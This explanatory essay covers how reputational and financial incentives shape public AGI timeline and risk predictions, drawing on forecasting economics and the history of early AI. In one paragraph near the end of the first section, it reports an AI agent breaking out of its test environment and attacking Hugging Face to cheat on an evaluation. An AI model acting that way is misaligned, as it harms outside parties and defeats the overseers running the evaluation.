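# Reputational incentives behind public predictions by AI researchers and executives

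## What do AI figures predict in public, and what might they gain by it?

People who build, study or criticise artificial intelligence (AI) often predict in interviews, essays, podcasts and press briefings when machines will match human abilities and how dangerous those machines will be. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, wrote that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and the energy to run it.

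Many AI figures who make public predictions stand to gain or lose by what they say. A company head may be raising money, a professor may be applying for a grant, and a critic may have a book to sell. How closely does a public forecast match what the speaker believes, and how closely do the forecasts that reach the public, taken together, match what informed people think?

### AGI, timelines and risk estimates

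Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people, but speakers define it differently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and elsewhere as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised both definitions in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She said the charter's wording depends on a value judgement about which work is valuable, and that "smarter" doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools.

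Other definitions differ more sharply. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) reports that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft once agreed on a financial test for AGI, which was whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, writes of "powerful AI" instead. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A company could pass the profit test with a far less capable system, or build Amodei's system before earning any money from it, so two people who both predict 2028 may be predicting different events.

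A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. The most useful timelines give a probability by a date, such as "a 50 percent chance by 2032", because other people can check them later. Public statements seldom do this. In September 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was possible "in a few thousand days (!)" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and five thousand is mid-2038. In February 2025 Altman wrote that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", while Amodei said the milestone "could come as early as 2026". In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", but said in the same sentence that it could also be "considerably further out".

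Someone who thinks AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026 can truthfully say that it "could come as early as 2026", and so can someone who thinks the chance is 90 percent. The phrase gives an earliest date but no latest one, so it wouldn't be refuted if AGI failed to arrive by the end of 2026. Altman came closer to a checkable claim in a 2025 interview with a German newspaper, when he said he would be "very surprised" if the world lacked "extraordinarily capable models" by 2030, models able to do things people cannot (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). That claim has a date and a rough level of confidence, but there is no agreed test of "extraordinarily capable".

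Forecasts given as a number of years from now are also harder to compare, because the starting point moves. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away. In October 2026 he put it at two to three years (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). Counted from the day he spoke, the earlier forecast covers 2028 to the start of 2030, and the later one covers late 2028 to late 2029. The range has narrowed, but its middle is still around 2029, so the timeline is shorter mostly because time has passed.

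A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, such as "a 10 percent chance that AI kills most people this century". People in the field often call it p(doom). A warning such as "AI could end humanity" is easy to confuse with a risk estimate, but it contains no number. Amodei's essay of January 2026 is a long warning, covering AI that seizes power and individuals who build biological weapons with its help. It gives no figure for p(doom), and Amodei writes that nothing in it "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

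By the autumn of 2026, loose use of the term AGI had led to a dispute over whether it was already here. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later say AGI arrived at about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, which cites another outlet. Altman had recently called the term "irrelevant" and a piece of marketing. Only weeks before, he had estimated that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026, as Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach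 AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reported from an interview with him. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, predicted that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, and offered to eat his hat if it did not.

These people agree on much of what Astra does but disagree about how to define the word. A speaker who can choose the definition after the event can hardly be proved wrong.

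### The speakers and their stakes

Six groups supply most of the public predictions. Company heads such as Altman, Amodei and Hassabis get the most attention. Researchers inside the companies also make predictions, and some disagree with the prevailing view. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. Academics such as Walsh and Johnson comment too. Safety organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, campaign or do research on the dangers. Sceptical commentators argue that the companies are selling a myth. Investors and hardware suppliers also make forecasts.

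The table lists what members of each group might gain, judging by the group's position. A particular person may care about none of these gains.

| Group | Possible gains from saying that AGI is near or dangerous | Possible gains from saying that AGI is distant or safe |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads | Capital, recruits, customers who fear falling behind, a hearing in government | Lighter regulation, calmer customers, no missed date to explain |
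| Company researchers | Higher value of their shares, standing inside the firm | Job security, where a warning would embarrass the employer |
| Academics | Press attention, grants for urgent topics | Standing among peers who distrust hype, grants for rival methods |
| Safety organisations | Donations, grants, influence over new laws | Credibility with officials who dislike alarm, access to companies |
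| Sceptical commentators | Little, beyond the notice that a change of mind attracts | Readers, book sales, speaking invitations |
| Investors and suppliers | Higher prices for what they own, more orders for chips | Lighter regulation, cheaper shares for those yet to buy |

Some of these stakes are documented. Altman published his "few thousand days" prediction while OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion, as TechSpot noted at the time. Fortune (2025) judged that talk of AGI had helped OpenAI raise billions and underpinned its partnership with Microsoft. Masayoshi Son, head of the investment group SoftBank, said "AGI is coming very, very soon" in January 2025, at the White House event that announced Stargate, a data-centre venture in which SoftBank was investing. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. It was his second such declaration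 in 2026, and TechSpot's headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, linked it to his business.

Warning of danger can also benefit AI companies, according to Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt. In Barfield's article, he paraphrases the companies' message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", which leaves the public dependent on the firm that gives the warning. Kersting offers no evidence that the people giving these warnings don't believe them, and he says he can understand the fears.

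The sceptics also have something to gain. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, argue that executives stretch the meaning of AGI to suit their business arrangements and to escape accountability. Their article's recommended reading includes their own book, *The AI Con*. Its sales depend on readers who suspect that AI is oversold, much as Huang's sales depend on buyers who expect AGI. Their claim about definitions should still be judged by the definitions themselves, and several do vary in the way they describe.

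### Four routes from incentive to public claim

A person's stated forecast is what they say in public, and their held belief is what they would say if nothing depended on the answer. Incentives can make the two differ, and they can also distort what the public hears even when the two match.

Most accusations concern misreporting, in which a speaker knowingly gives a forecast that differs from what they believe. It is the only one of the routes that involves lying. For example, an executive might privately expect AGI in 2040 but tell investors 2028, or privately fear a catastrophe but tell a legislator that the risks are modest.

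People may also come to sincerely believe what benefits them, for example by reading encouraging news more closely than the rest. An engineer whose savings are in company shares could drift toward predicting early dates for AI milestones this way, and a professor who has spent thirty years on a rival method could drift toward late ones. An anonymous questionnaire would not reveal either bias, because both would believe their answers.

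People's predictions may also match their employers' interests because they chose jobs that fit views they already held. In Barfield's article, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, explains the gulf between companies and universities by saying that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the firms pursuing them. The same sorting presumably happens at safety organisations, which attract people who already worry about AI.

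The effect could be large. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found that people working specifically on AGI predicted much earlier dates than other AI researchers did. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, published by the group, estimates that selection biases published predictions by "roughly decades". The estimate is based on only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000, and some of the gap might reflect the specialists' knowledge rather than who chose to specialise.

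Finally, a claim may reach the public because it is striking. If twenty forecasters study the same weather map and only one expects the storm of the century, that forecaster gets on the evening news. A milder form of this selection can happen without journalists. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the hypothetical example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it, while the others leave it out because it falls outside their subject. Taking the middle of each decade, the ten predictions average 2050, but the five that appear in print average 2025, even though every author was candid.

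Press coverage also tends to drop hedges. Semafor opened its report on Amodei's essay by saying that powerful AI "could be two years away", which is only the near end of his range. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, leaves out Brockman's "I think" and "might". The headline has some basis, given what Fried reports of his personal view, but a reader who saw nothing else would think him more definite than he was. News outlets can also republish old forecasts. In June 2026, Fortune reissued its September 2025 story about Altman and 2030, opening with the claim that this was possibly his "boldest prediction yet" and ending with a note about the earlier version.

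Several of these influences may shape a single prediction reported in a newspaper. For example, an optimist might join a company, grow more optimistic as its shares rise, and round a predicted date down when speaking to investors. A sub-editor might then cut the word "perhaps" before publication.

### A motive is a reason to check

Knowing that a speaker profits from a claim is a reason to check it, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. If a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and then hears an executive predict it, the executive's incentive alone is no reason to lower that estimate.

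- If the executive would say it with 90 percent probability whether or not AGI is coming by then, the statement carries no information. The listener stays at 30 percent.
- If the executive would say it with 90 percent probability when AGI is coming and 60 percent when it is not, the listener should move up to about 39 percent.
- For a speaker with nothing at stake, who would say it with 90 percent probability in the one case and 20 percent in the other, the figure rises to about 66 percent.

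An executive's wish for investment reduces how much a listener should raise their estimate after hearing the executive predict AGI by 2030, possibly to zero. A listener who started at 30 percent should end lower only if the executive is more likely to make that prediction when AGI is not coming by 2030 than when it is, and a wish for investment does not by itself produce that pattern.

People with a stake in AI may also know more about it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that company leaders are obviously selected for being bullish on AGI and want to raise funds. It still argues against discounting their views entirely, because they see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, if somewhat too optimistic. Checking that claim about their accuracy would require comparing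 dated predictions with outcomes.

In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on an evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that some people called the incident a marketing stunt. OpenAI may well have benefited from looking powerful, or suffered from looking careless, but finding out whether the attack was staged requires examining the intrusion. Denials of a motive also need to be checked against evidence. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. A chief executive would say this whether or not they meant it. OpenAI's decision to slow Astra's release for extra safety testing, which Fried also reports, is better evidence, because the company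 gives something up by delaying.

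## Why would someone who cares about reputation misstate a forecast?

Economists who study professional forecasters have found that wanting a reputation for good judgement can make forecasts less honest, even though the obvious way to earn a name for accuracy is to be accurate. Forecasters may want that reputation even if they have no shares to sell and no grant to win.

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares two motives. In reputational forecasting, forecasters want an audience to conclude that they are well informed, which tends to pull their forecasts toward what everyone already thinks. In contest forecasting, they want to beat rivals under rules fixed in advance, which pushes their forecasts away from the common view. Neither motive depends on what listeners do with the forecast, such as buying shares.

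### A consensus of 2040 and a private signal of 2030

Suppose the public consensus is that AGI will arrive in 2040, and a researcher has seen unpublished results that point to 2030. Economists call such private information a signal. If the consensus and the signal are equally reliable, she should weight them equally, and her honest forecast is 2035.

Now suppose her audience takes every forecast to be honest and, once AGI arrives, judges how good her information was. From a forecast of 2035, the audience can work out that her signal was 2030. But she expects AGI in about 2035, so she expects her signal to look five years off. If she says 2037.5 instead, the audience will infer a signal of 2035. That matches her best guess, so she can expect to look better informed by giving a slightly worse forecast.

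In general, the honest forecast gives the signal a weight of τ/(τ + ν), where τ measures the reliability of the signal and ν that of the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the forecaster does best by squaring that weight. In the example, the weight falls from a half to a quarter, so she forecasts 2037.5, a quarter of the way from the consensus of 2040 to her signal of 2030. She shades her forecast toward the consensus because the audience is trying to judge her information. If listeners committed to measuring only the gap between her forecast and the outcome, her best choice would be the honest forecast of 2035.

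Listeners may come to expect the shading and correct for it. They would then read 2037.5 as a signal of 2030, which gives her a reason to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that there is no equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by changing what they do, where she reveals exactly what she knows. Listeners can still believe her if she tells them less. In the simplest equilibrium, she says only "before 2040" or "after 2040", which removes the bias but leaves out much of what she knows. If the consensus has a standard deviation of ten years, listeners who hear "before 2040" should move their best guess to about 2034. They would do the same if her signal had been 2039, because she would have used the same words.

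A vague date such as Altman's "few thousand days" isn't enough to show that the speaker is protecting a reputation, because the speaker may just be unsure.

A contest can change the forecast a researcher should give. Suppose a magazine offers a prize for the closest forecast, and she has many rivals whose signals are as reliable as hers. She still thinks 2035 is the most likely date, but dates close to it are almost as likely, and her rivals' forecasts cluster around 2040. Moving somewhat earlier barely lowers her chance of being right and leaves fewer people to share the prize with. If all her rivals were honest, her best entry under the formulas would be 2030, which ignores the consensus altogether. Once every entrant reasons this way, the rivals spread out and she gains less by moving. She then puts a weight of (√5 − 1)/2, or roughly 0.62, on her signal, which gives a forecast of about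 2033.8.

The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic whose private evidence points to 2050.

| What the forecaster faces | Forecast with a signal of 2030 | Forecast with a signal of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| No strategic motive | 2035 | 2045 |
| An audience that expects honesty | 2037.5 | 2042.5 |
| An audience that allows for shading | "Before 2040" | "After 2040" |
| A contest in which everyone plays to win | About 2033.8 | About 2046.2 |

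Neither ambition inherently pushes forecasts towards early dates. When forecasters compete, enthusiasts and sceptics both exaggerate their views, so public debate can look more polarised than their actual beliefs.

The shading toward 2040 also depends on the researcher knowing no more about her own ability than her audience does. If she knows that she is unusually good, she will want to show it, and she can do so by exaggerating her difference from the consensus, because better-informed people tend to hold views further from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasters who don't know their ability will be cautious and that those who know it well enough will exaggerate. This suggests that newcomers will stay close to the consensus and veterans will stray from it.

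### Ten forecasters and one prize

Forecasters may give different answers even when they hold the same beliefs. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who share all their information and agree on the probability of every outcome. These economists still make different forecasts, because publicity goes to whoever proves right.

Suppose ten commentators must say whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and all ten put the chance at 20 percent. Those who are right will equally share publicity worth $100,000. If all ten say no, each has an 80 percent chance of a $10,000 share, worth $8,000 on average. A commentator who switched to yes would have a 20 percent chance of the whole prize, worth $20,000 on average, so someone will switch.

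The switching stops when eight say no and two say yes.

- Each of the eight expects 0.8 × $100,000 ÷ 8, which is $10,000.
- Each of the two expects 0.2 × $100,000 ÷ 2, which is also $10,000.
- If one of the eight switched to yes, three people would share that side, and the switcher would expect only $6,667.
- If one of the two switched to no, nine people would share that side, and the switcher would expect $8,889.

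Nobody gains by switching, so two people now publicly predict AGI by 2030 although they think it has only a one-in-five chance. A journalist who interviews one of them hears a prediction that no one on the panel believes, but polling all ten would show that 20 percent say yes, which is the probability they all assign to AGI by 2030. Laster and colleagues derive the general rule that the spread of forecasts matches the spread of probabilities when forecasters care only about publicity. The forecasts as a group remain informative, provided the press reports all of them and not just the two striking ones.

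Employers can reduce the spread of predictions by docking forecasters' pay when they are wrong. If each commentator also loses $15,000 for being wrong, predicting yes costs $12,000 on average and predicting no costs $3,000, and only one commentator still says yes. If the penalty is $25,000, all ten say no. Laster and colleagues therefore expected forecasters whose employers value accuracy to cluster, and those whose income depends on publicity to make the outlying predictions.

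### Agreeing with whoever spoke first

In both examples, everyone forecasts at the same time. Public forecasts about AI come out one after another, though, and most forecasters already know what prominent people have said.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. They assumed that able managers tend to see the same evidence, while poor judges see mostly noise. A manager who contradicts a colleague therefore suggests to the market that at least one of them is a poor judge. Copying the colleague gives the manager an excuse if both turn out to be wrong, because the same evidence can mislead all able managers.

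In a comment on that article in 2000, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding can occur even if able people's errors are unrelated. Suppose an engineer and a columnist both start out thinking there is a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2035, and each then receives private evidence that points the right way 70 percent of the time. The engineer speaks first and says yes. Discouraging evidence would have lowered her estimate to 39 percent and led her to say no, so everyone can infer that her evidence was encouraging. The columnist's evidence is discouraging, which cancels hers and leaves him at 60 percent. He wants the audience to think his evidence pointed the right way, and yes is still the likelier outcome, so he says yes too. He would have said the same with encouraging evidence, so his answer reveals nothing about which kind he received. A third commentator therefore faces the same choice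 as the columnist did, despite having heard two people agree.

The columnist hasn't lied, because he does think yes is more likely. People who don't care about their reputation may also copy earlier speakers, simply because those speakers know something. The harm is that the audience misses information, since ten people who agree in sequence may be passing on only one person's evidence.

Experts with strong reputations may be less inclined to follow others' forecasts. In the model of *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, experts with high standing trust their own information more and suffer less from a bad outcome. Herding is also more likely in the model when experts' information is closely correlated, as it probably is in AI, where people read the same papers and try the same new systems at about the same time.

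### Evidence from economists and stock analysts

Laster and colleagues tested their theory on 1,197 year-ahead forecasts of American economic growth, made by 129 organisations between 1976 and 1995 and collected by the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Independent consultants, who depend most on publicity, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average. Industrial corporations, which use forecasts for their own planning, differed by 0.37 points. The type of employer accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus.

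The consultants deviated most from the consensus and also had the largest errors. The consensus beat all but one of the 38 organisations with long enough records, and none of those that beat it between 1977 and 1986 did so again between 1987 and 1995, so an economist who wanted only to be accurate could have copied it.

These figures fit the publicity theory, but they don't rule out sincere overconfidence. People with unusual views may be more likely to set up their own consultancies. Laster and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann of forecasts of interest rates on US Treasury bills. When a forecaster went 0.1 percentage points above the previous month's consensus, the forecast error rose by between 0.056 and 0.079 points. Ehrbeck and Waldmann thought that forecasters trusted their own views too much. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* partly supports that reading,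 because it documents that individuals revise their forecasts too far in response to news, including people who don't call themselves professional forecasters and presumably have less publicity to gain.

Honest forecasts are also easily mistaken for herding. The researcher with a signal of 2030 honestly says 2035, and if AGI arrives in 2030, she will seem to have followed the consensus. Honest people who share much of their information produce forecasts that bunch together and miss extreme outcomes. A better test is whether forecasts above the consensus turn out, on average, to be too high. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite work by Eric Zitzewitz that applied a version of this test to stock analysts and found strong exaggeration. They also cite Michael Keane and David Runkle, who found that such tests are weaker than they look, because one surprise can make everyone's forecast wrong at once.

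Owen Lamont's 2002 study also supports the prediction about age. Using *Business Week*'s annual survey of economists, he found that older forecasters strayed further from the consensus. Laster and colleagues describe an earlier version of the study, which found unconventional forecasts among economists whose firms bore their names. Both groups may feel safe enough to say what they think, or they may have learned that they benefit from being noticed, and Lamont's results are consistent with either explanation.

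Researchers can follow stock analysts from job to job, which lets them study how forecasts affect careers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, even when compared with experienced analysts of equal accuracy. An inexperienced analyst therefore has a reason to keep an unusual opinion private, even if it is correct.

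*Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003), a larger study, found that employers also reward optimistic forecasts. It covered 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Hong and Kubik had no salary data, so they counted a move to a prestigious house as a success and a move away from one as a failure. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52 percent more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62 percent more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were most often above the consensus were 90 percent more likely to move up and 38 percent less likely to move down.

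In an ordinary year, fewer than 3 in 100 eligible analysts moved up, so even among the optimists only about 5 in 100 did. The pattern is still informative, because brokerage houses earn fees and commissions when investors are enthusiastic. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when the analyst's employer had taken the company public. Accuracy also mattered less during the dot-com boom, between 1996 and 2000. Hong and Kubik's data can't rule out that optimistic analysts had other qualities employers liked, such as being good with clients.

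Bold forecasts can still be trustworthy. Clement and Tse (2005) sorted analysts' revisions into those that moved toward the consensus and those that broke away from it. The bold forecasts were more accurate and came more often from analysts with experience and a good record. Laster and colleagues found the reverse among independent economists. A bold forecast can reflect private information that cautious people are holding back, or it can be a bid for attention, and a listener needs to know the forecaster's record to tell which is more likely.

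Forecasters who depart from the consensus and turn out to be wrong don't always return to it. *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* reports that analysts whose unusual forecast of a company's quarterly earnings proves wrong become more committed to an unusual view of that company. They may do this out of pride, or because they expect that backing down would hurt their reputation more than a second error.

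### Fame and confidence

Pundits' forecasts, unlike analysts', aren't routinely checked. The psychologist Philip Tetlock checked forecasts about politics and economics that 284 experts made over nearly two decades, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts the media consulted most tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock linked this to a style of thinking. Experts who explained everything by one big idea gave more extreme forecasts and did worse, especially over long periods, but they made better media guests than colleagues who often qualified their claims. It is unclear from the correlation whether fame made experts overconfident or producers preferred people who already were.

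Experiments on how audiences judge forecasters have had mixed results. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Paul Price and Eric Stone asked people to compare financial advisers who gave probabilities that various shares would rise. Participants tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities and to consider that adviser more knowledgeable, even though the moderate adviser's figures matched the outcomes better. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a numerical probability. Forecasters can apparently give a probability such as 30 percent without losing respect if they sound confident when they give it.

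Audiences can also punish misplaced confidence. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had mock jurors read testimony. The jurors found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one at first, but found the hesitant witness more credible after learning of an error in the testimony.

### How far this applies to predictions about AI

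Much of the theory applies easily to AI forecasts. Surveys and prominent commentators provide a rough public consensus about AGI, and some people have private information, especially those who work with unreleased models. Listeners want to know who is well informed. Someone who correctly predicts a surprising advance will gain more attention than someone who agreed with the majority.

The theory of reputational shading assumes that listeners eventually learn whether a forecast was right, so it is harder to apply when the outcome is far off. A company's earnings become known within the year, but a researcher who names 2040 in 2026 must wait 14 years to be proved right or wrong. Until then, listeners have to judge her by other means. If they are colleagues who compare her with the rest of the field, she has a reason to stay near their views. If they have nothing to compare her forecast with,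 she can have a reason to exaggerate instead. Ottaviani and Sørensen point to a model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in which the truth never comes out, and managers who know their own ability exaggerate their private information to look able. One would therefore expect the same researcher to sound more cautious at a conference than on a podcast, but the studies of economists and analysts don't test that.

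In the contest with ten commentators, the prize arrives only after 2030, but in practice a striking prediction about AGI brings interviews and invitations at once, before anyone knows whether it is right. Laster and colleagues mention a rival to their own theory that fits this better, which they call the Rolodex hypothesis, after the desktop card index. Under this hypothesis, journalists who need an extreme view call the person known for supplying one, whether or not that person's past predictions came true. A forecaster should therefore be a permanent optimist or a permanent pessimist, whereas in the contest model the same person could say yes one year and no the next.

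A contest also needs agreement about who won. Since AGI has no agreed definition, all ten commentators might claim victory in 2030. The two could point to what the latest system can do, and the eight to what it can't. There would then be almost no penalty for being wrong, and in the example people gave the answer they thought more likely because of that penalty.

The small number of forecasts may matter as much as the delay. The analysts in Hong and Kubik's records each followed about nine companies a year, and the researchers averaged accuracy over three years, so each average covered about 27 results. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be skilled, and right 70 percent of the time, or to be guessing by coin toss. After 19 correct answers out of 27, the listener can be about 91 percent sure that the forecaster is skilled, compared with 58 percent after a single correct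 answer. A person who predicts the date of AGI gets one result at most, so either a spectacular success or a failure would be weak evidence about their judgement.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also assume that forecasters can't influence the outcome and have no stake in what listeners do. Both assumptions fail for the head of an AI company, who decides how much to spend on reaching AGI and needs investors to believe in it. The optimistic stock analysts are probably a better guide to that case than the researcher with her signal of 2030.

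The theory fits short-range predictions best, such as whether a named model will score above a stated threshold on a test by next June. The result arrives soon, most people will accept it, and the same person can make dozens of such predictions in a few years.

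## What happened when early AI researchers promised too much?

In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. He and his collaborator Allen Newell published the prediction in 1958. It had a deadline and a clear test, which most forecasts about AI lack. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997, about thirty years after the deadline.

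In a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the best-known early AI forecasts to their original sources. I. J. Good, who appears several times in the table, was a British mathematician and codebreaker. Marvin Minsky co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

| Made in | Speaker | Forecast | End of the stated period |
|---|---|---|---|
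| 1957 | Simon | A computer is world chess champion within 10 years | 1967 |
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years | 1980 |
| 1965 | Good | A machine far beyond any human intellect, "more probable than not" this century | 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 |
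| 1970 | Good | The same machine in about 1994, give or take 10 years | 2004 |

Good gave his predictions as ranges and revised them publicly. Between 1959 and 1970, his central estimate moved from 1979 to 1994.

Simon's sentence about "any work" is usually dated to 1965, when he published a book on automation, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. That doubt seems too generous, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Machines are most useful where their lead is largest, which can leave the other jobs to people. In the same year, Simon also predicted that machines could replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

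The most extreme early forecast may have been invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the journalist, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky had a motive to disown an embarrassing forecast, but he did so when the article appeared, before anyone could know it was wrong.

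Many early researchers expected slow progress. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications gave no timeline, and he suggests sceptics may have had less reason to write one down.

### Who paid for early AI

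American military agencies paid for most of the early AI research. The historian Thomas Haigh describes the arrangements in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. Newell and Simon began collaborating at the RAND Corporation, which served the Air Force, and the Air Force and Navy supported Minsky. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly outspent all the world's other funders of AI combined. AI had produced little that anyone could sell, and Haigh argues that the field's health therefore depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close.

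ARPA gave money to well-connected groups without formal competition and without requiring specific results or dates, so a researcher who missed a public forecast broke no agreement. The best evidence that the need for money inflated claims comes from Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory. He told a journalist in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Winston is more believable because he was admitting a fault in his own field, but he didn't say whose forecasts he meant. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, gave a more innocent explanation in 2006, saying that AI had turned out to be harder than the founders thought.

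### Pierce, Dreyfus and Lighthill

The optimists met resistance early. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce later chaired a committee on machine translation, which reported in 1966 that no machine could translate general scientific text or was likely to soon. The American government then stopped paying for translation projects.

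The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early critique in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", his 1965 report for RAND. He argued that programs built on explicit rules had made quick gains on simple problems and then stalled, because people rely on a sense of what matters that such rules do not capture. Few AI researchers responded, and Muehlhauser found that those who did often misrepresented him. Some histories still treat Dreyfus as badly informed. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them until he read the report. He judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons, though he admits he had fifty years of hindsight. Dreyfus also made himself easier to dismiss by taking a hostile tone and by writing that "digital computers" could not do things when he meant computers programmed in the style of the time.

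In Britain, criticism threatened AI's funding. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an independent view of the field. He spent two months on the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), in which he sorted AI research into three categories.

- Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters.
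- Category B was the building of general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the other two.
- Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system.

Lighthill saw respectable progress in automation and brain modelling, despite frequent disappointments, but he saw little reason to fund work on robots. He argued that without that work, AI was not a single field.

### Did the promises cause the cuts?

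Historians have found other causes for the first "AI winter", the loss of funding in Britain and the United States that is usually attributed to researchers promising too much and Lighthill exposing them. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's papers to show that the council that commissioned his supposedly independent report had steered it from the start. Lighthill had also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he was unlikely to favour general-purpose robots. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Agar cites a 1982 letter in which Lighthill wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

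In the United States, Congress barred ARPA in 1973 from funding research without a direct military purpose. Legislators worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, and the restriction would have hurt AI laboratories even if Simon had never made his prediction about chess.

Haigh also doubts that the field as a whole shrank, while accepting that the elite laboratories may have suffered. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership reflects interest rather than research funding, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

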